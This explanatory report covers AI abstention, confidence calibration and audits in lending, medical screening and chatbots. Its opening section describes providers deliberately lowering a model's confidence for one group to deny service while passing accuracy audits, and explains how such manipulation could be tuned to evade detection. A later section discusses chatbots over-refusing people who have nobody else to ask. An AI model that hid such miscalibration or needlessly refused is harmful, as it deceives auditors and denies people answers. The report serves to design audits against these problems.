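Researchers have shown that a provider can make a model look unsure about a chosen group without making its answers less accurate. An audit of accuracy alone would miss this, but a calibration audit can detect it because the model's confidence scores for that group are much lower than its accuracy justifies.

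| Test data | Group's share of cases | Overall accuracy, before and after | Overall calibration error, before and after | Calibration error in the affected confidence band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Income above $50,000 | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Age from a photograph | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points |

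The paper suggests that an auditor might tolerate an overall calibration error of 1 to 3 points. At 3 points, the manipulated loan and income models would both pass, while the unmanipulated age model would fail. The manipulation is much easier to see in the affected band, and the proposed audit checks every band separately. A firm could make detection harder by lowering the scores less, but its threshold would then separate the group less cleanly from everyone else.

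The audit also has to stop the provider from inventing scores for the occasion, without making it hand over its model. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. The provider commits to one model, which it can't then swap during the audit.
2. For each case in a reference set with known answers, it proves that the score came from that model.
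3. It proves that the scores are in the right confidence bands and that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every band is within the tolerance.
4. The auditor learns whether the model passed, and nothing else about it.

For the loan model, this took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so 9,000 cases would take about an hour. The estimate for the age model is 333 seconds per face, or almost four days for 1,000 faces. A large language model would presumably need far more computation. The proof covers only the committed model, so the regulator also needs a way to confirm that customers' scores come from that model.

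Detection depends on the reference set including enough people from the affected group. The signal weakened as the researchers removed more of these people from the set. The auditor can supply the set, which is harder to game but more expensive, or let the provider supply it and trust that it is representative. The method also assumes that the model was well calibrated initially. Calibration can drift by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues say a failed audit should prompt an investigation, not be treated as proof of intent.

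### Auditing one confidence band

Suppose a provider has inflated its middling scores. It reports 91% confidence on cases where it is right only 85% of the time, and an auditor checks a random sample. If the 91% were true, the share of right answers in n cases would vary by chance with a standard error of

√(0.91 × 0.09 / n).

With 200 cases, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. If the auditor finds 170 right answers, or 85%, the 6-point gap is about three standard errors. An honest provider would do that badly less than 1% of the time. With 50 cases, the standard error is 4.0 points, so the same gap is about one and a half standard errors. An honest provider would make eight or more errors about 8% of the time, so the auditor has grounds for suspicion but no proof.

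The sample won't always show exactly 85%. If the auditor flags any shortfall of more than two standard errors, it will catch this provider about three-quarters of the time with a sample of 200 cases, and about a third of the time with a sample of 50.

Detecting smaller exaggerations takes far larger samples. It takes about 820 cases for a 3-point gap from the claimed figure to equal three standard errors, and about 7,400 for a 1-point gap. A provider that knows the sample size can estimate how much it can exaggerate without being caught.

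These figures assume that errors are independent, as the standard bank test does. If the 200 cases come from ten hospitals, 20 from each, one badly adjusted scanner could cause several errors. With a mild correlation of 0.05 between cases from the same hospital, the 200 cases provide only as much information as about 103 independent ones, and the gap shrinks to 2.1 standard errors.

Lawmakers also have to decide who benefits when the evidence is thin. Tests of bank models often treat the bank's estimate as cautious enough until the data show otherwise, so a small sample protects the bank. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), on safety audits of platforms, describes a stricter option, in which regulators with limited labelled data use the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. If 85% of 50 answers in a band were right, the regulator would treat the band as about 75% accurate, and the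 provider would have to abstain.

That removes the reward for having little data, but it burdens honest newcomers. A provider whose answers are right 91% of the time would need about 2,200 checked cases to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 90%. A regulator could let such a provider start with a person reviewing every answer, then phase out the review as checked cases accumulate.

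### What a regulator would need

Regulators first need outcome data, including for cases on which the system abstained. Without these data, nobody can tell whether a low score was justified. The regulator could require a lender to lend to a small random sample of its "uncertain" applicants, or use repayment records from other lenders that accepted them.

Large enough samples are hardest to get for small groups. The loan test in *Confidential Guardian* used 9,000 reference cases, only about 194 of them from the affected group. A random sample of 1,000 of those cases would have included about 22 from that group, so an auditor should deliberately include more people from small groups. But checking many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent checks and a limit of two standard errors, an honest provider has more than a one-in-three chance of failing at least one. After a first failure,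 the auditor should therefore test a larger sample before any penalty is imposed.

A fixed test population stops providers from choosing an easy mix of cases. The regulator should draw the cases from real use, test every provider's system on the same ones, and keep them secret, or developers will train on them. It should also check live cases without notice. When patients or equipment change, the regulator should decide when to update the set, and report results on both the old and new sets once so that the figures remain comparable.

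Firms should report abstention rates for each group, because an overall rate can hide differences between groups. If a lender that normally abstains on 30% of applicants starts abstaining on everyone in a group that makes up 2.2% of them, its overall rate rises only to about 31.5%. The report should also include how long deferred applicants waited, how many gave up and how many eventually got a loan. A high rate for one group isn't enough to show bad faith, since groups can differ without anyone intending it. The auditor should compare the system's confidence scores for the group with actual outcomes, and look more closely if the system gives 70% confidence for people about whom it is right 94% of the time.

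Someone independent has to check the scores that providers report. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found in *Supranational Supervision* that national bank supervisors in Europe had treated larger banks more leniently. When the European Central Bank took over, it made banks hold more capital against loans to the same companies and treated banks more equally, but the banks' risk models also became less informative. An AI regulator that tightened its audits could see a similar loss if providers responded with cruder scores that were easier to defend. It should therefore test how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as whether they are calibrated.

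## Who loses access when systems abstain

When a system abstains, somebody has to wait, travel or go without an answer. Trials can badly understate how many people that affects. In the IDx-DR retinopathy trial, about 4% of participants got no result. When nurses in Thai clinics used a similar system from Google, it rejected more than a fifth of their images.

### Rejected images in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients. Half of those specialists worked in Bangkok, and most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system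 could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. They found that its standard for image quality was hard to meet in the conditions where nurses worked. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any too poor to read reliably, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes thought the trip was pointless because the rejected scan looked healthy to them.

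Some of these patients were probably worse off than before the AI was introduced, when a specialist might have been able to read the same imperfect photograph without the patient having to travel.

The researchers then changed the study's protocol for cases where the system abstained. Eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel, which spared patients unnecessary journeys, missed work and worry, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

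It is harder to tell how many people get no result today. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. It referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines eye disease, poor vision and unreadable images. The trial also ended in March 2020, so it isn't evidence about a later version. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports over a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, some with a result in two minutes. Many of those people might otherwise have waited weeks, but the total doesn't show how many the system turned away.

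People who get no result aren't a random sample. In Scotland's screening programme, which involved no AI, patients with unreadable photographs were older than the rest, with an average age of 72. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 of them to their next screening. About 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had it, and 28% had unreadable images again. Among those with a readable image the second time, roughly one in seven had the disease. When photographs fail, the programme offers a slit-lamp examination, which uses a microscope to look into the eye. A clinic without that option would have no way to tell which of these patients had the disease.

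### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

A confidence threshold can also serve some groups worse than others, even when every image is clear. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets on which earlier research had shown that models learn misleading shortcuts. One of them, MultiNLI, has about 412,000 pairs of sentences, and the model must work out how the sentences in each pair are logically related, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words and fail on pairs where they mislead.

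| Group of sentence pairs | Accuracy when the model answers everything | Accuracy when it answers half |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Second-lowest accuracy | 77% | 95% |

Abstaining made the answers more accurate for both groups, but the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On another dataset, where the model predicts hair colour from photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the model abstained more.

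This happens when the model already serves the groups unequally before it abstains. Jones and colleagues plot each answer's confidence as a positive number if the answer is right and a negative number if it is wrong. They prove that if a group's plot is symmetrical and roughly bell-shaped, more abstention raises accuracy for that group when the model was right on at least half of it before abstaining, and lowers accuracy otherwise.

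An example from their X-ray dataset makes the second case less strange. The model has to spot fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and those are the patients whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. Say there are 100 of them, and the model is confidently wrong on 40, confidently right on 20, and unsure about 40, of which it gets half right. Its accuracy is 40%. If it abstains on the 40 unsure cases, it is right on 20 of the remaining 60, or 33%. (These numbers are invented. In the real X-ray data the model started above 50% on this group, and more abstention sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.)

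Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so a regulator who looked only at the average would have approved the threshold every time. Jones and colleagues got much better results from models trained to do well on their worst group instead of on average. Those models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining then helped the worst group too. But this training requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to, and developers often don't.

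### The same threshold for two groups

Abstention can affect groups unequally even if the confidence scores are accurate for everyone. The 1,000 cases from the earlier example might come from two groups, with the system equally well calibrated for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases scored 98% | 620 | 80 |
| Cases scored 85% | 130 | 70 |
| Cases scored 60% | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers with no threshold | 6.5% | 16.1% |
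| Cases deferred at a 90% threshold | 22.5% | 60% |
| Errors after deferral, if people err on 10% of deferred cases | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Cases that lose a right answer, if nobody takes the deferred ones | 17.6% | 44.8% |

With a 90% threshold, the system is wrong on 2% of the cases it answers in each group, so an audit of its answers would show no disparity. But it defers 60% of group B's cases and 22.5% of group A's.

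Whether that harms group B depends on who takes the deferred cases. If people who err 10% of the time take them, group B's error rate falls by nine points and group A's by less than three. If nobody takes them, almost half of group B loses an answer that would have been right. The 23% break-even from the earlier example also differs slightly between the groups, at 22% for group A and 25% for group B.

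A staff shortage has an effect in between. If staff can handle only 200 of the 300 deferred cases, chosen at random, 7.5% of group A and 20% of group B get nothing.

A lender could create this pattern deliberately as a pretext to turn people away, but it also appears when a group is small and the provider has too little data on it. Requiring equal deferral rates wouldn't fix it. With an 80% threshold for group B alone, the system would defer 25% of that group, close to the rate for group A, but 8% of its answers to group B would be wrong. The system would also have to know each person's group, which the law may not allow it to use. Better data on group B would lower both its deferral rate and its error rate.

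### Breast screening, where someone is waiting

Patients lose much less from deferral when it sends them back to the care they would have had anyway. RSNA reports that in the Dutch mammography study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. Their exams would have gone to two radiologists, as they did without the system. Verboom says that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, so the women who might object are those whose scores are certain.

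*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the best trial of AI in screening, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and the software also marked suspicious spots.

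| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The 12% drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Detection improved across ages and breast densities, which bears on the concern that some groups would benefit less than others. Radiologists also had 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

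The trial is excellent evidence that software can redirect radiologists' attention without leaving women worse off, but it is weaker evidence for abstention because it routed scans by cancer risk rather than uncertainty. A scan with a low but unreliable risk score would have gone to one radiologist, whereas a rule based on uncertainty would have sent it to two. Every scan was also read by at least one radiologist, so no woman depended on the software alone.

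*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed up the simulation by Leibig and colleagues with a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. Vara's software tagged exams it rated as normal with high confidence, raised an alert if a radiologist passed an exam it rated as highly suspicious, and left the rest untagged. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate.

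The radiologists still read every exam, but spent a median of 16 seconds on those tagged normal and 30 on untagged ones. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged exams in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. The researchers calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher if nobody had read the tagged exams. However, the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment. Some of the authors were Vara employees.

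### Deferral rules that haven't met a waiting room

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, is a more direct attempt at deferral. It learns from past cases when to accept a diagnostic model's score and when to hand the case to a clinician. On a set of old British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms for three of the five commercial systems tested. For the other two, no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have helped significantly, which is a reason for caution about requiring deferral for every product.

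All of this came from stored records, in what Google DeepMind calls "hypothetical medical settings". Those records already contain the clinician's opinion, so when the system defers, the patient never has to wait for it.

Google has since run its mammography system live in London, without CoDoC's deferral rule and without letting the results affect anyone's care. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the threshold using scans from 2016. In 2023, at two screening services, the system flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, lowering the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. They found no systematic disparities between demographic groups, but some groups had too few cancers to draw firm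 conclusions.

The share of cases that a threshold defers could drift in the same way. A hospital that hired radiologists based on the deferral rate in its old data might find on the first day that the queue has twice as many exams as it planned for.

Some systems defer nearly all the work that needs an expert. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images from inside the digestive tract. Accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when the model answered only the quarter of cases it was most confident about, but it was mostly good at recognising normal cases and caught only 61% of the abnormalities in that quarter. The other three quarters contained most of the remaining abnormal cases and had to go to specialists. Such a model saves some time in a hospital with plenty of specialists, but leaves three in four patients without an answer in a hospital that has none.

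### Chatbots and people with nobody else to ask

A chatbot that declines a medical question usually has nobody to pass it to, so telling a user who has no doctor to see one amounts to a refusal. Direct measurements of how such refusals harm people are hard to find, so most of the argument has to rest on what those people would do without an answer.

The loss is smaller than chatbots' test scores suggest. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but volunteers did worse using them than using a Google search, because of how they prompted the chatbots. In the experiment on hedged medical answers, people who could use the internet but not the AI did better than people who saw the AI's answers, though that AI was deliberately unreliable. If a refusal sends someone to a good health website, it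 may do no harm.

But not everyone can find that website or understand it. If a user can phone a nurse who is wrong 10% of the time, the chatbot should answer only above 80% confidence, as in the earlier example of deferral to a person. If a user's only alternative is her own guess, which is free but wrong half the time, the chatbot should answer above 50%. At 65% confidence, a refusal helps the first user but makes the second more likely to be wrong, and the chatbot generally can't distinguish between them.

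This assumes the second user would guess if the system abstained. If she would instead go to hospital to be safe, a wrong answer that reassures her is much worse than a refusal. So her lack of a doctor isn't a reason to answer every question, particularly about chest pain.

Refusing to answer can do more harm when the question is legal. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have ten days to respond to an eviction notice. If a chatbot isn't sure whether she has a good defence and refuses to discuss the case, she might miss the deadline and lose by default. The chatbot could instead tell her where to find the deadline on the notice, explain how to file a response, and say that it doesn't know whether her defence will succeed. A rule that counts only complete answers and complete refusals would give the provider no credit for this partial answer.

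A calibrated chatbot will tend to report lower confidence on questions about rare diseases or small jurisdictions, and on questions in languages with little training text. A single confidence threshold for answering would therefore make it abstain most often for people who already struggle to get these questions answered.

Providers may refuse far more than the law intends if errors cost them much more than refusals. By Chow's rule, a provider that pays $100 for an error and loses 10 cents when it turns away a user on a free plan should answer only above 99.9% confidence. The system in the 1,000-case example would refuse everyone, because its highest confidence score is 98%. A rule on abstention should therefore count needless refusals as failures, as the FDA's 2026 discussion paper would, and test for them with questions from people who say they have nobody else to ask.

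### Whether the deferred case reaches someone in time

The eye clinic example shows how much it matters what happens after the system rejects an image. Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease that needs treatment. The system rejects a fifth of the images, at the same rate for sick and healthy people, and catches 72 of the 80 cases (90%) in the rest. The other 20 sick people get no result.

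| What happens to patients with rejected images | Sick people found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A specialist reviews the image remotely and catches 80% | **88** |
| Patients must travel to a specialist who misses nothing, and half of them go | 82 |
| Nothing | 72 |
| The system answers anyway and catches half | 82 |

In this example, abstaining and making patients travel detects no more disease than letting the system guess from bad photographs, though guessing would raise more false alarms. Remote review detects more than either because every patient gets a review, even though the specialist works from a poor image.

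Abstention can also make patients wait longer. A specialist clinic that can see 50 patients a week and gets 45 referrals has no lasting backlog. If an AI system adds ten deferred patients a week, the queue grows by five a week, reaching 130 people after six months and 260 after a year. By then, a new patient waits more than five weeks. Ranji, of the University of California, San Francisco, worries about the same limit on a larger scale. AI may lead to more tests and speed up some diagnoses, but if nobody has time to do the extra biopsies and read the extra scans, other patients will wait longer.

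A rule that requires AI systems to abstain should also require that someone competent decide each deferred case before the delay does harm. A mammogram can probably wait some days for a radiologist, while a suspected stroke can't wait an hour. A regulator could set a time limit for each use and require deployers to report how many deferred people in each group got a decision in time. A hospital or clinic that can't meet the limit should either pay for more staff or show that abstaining is still better than using the system's best guess.
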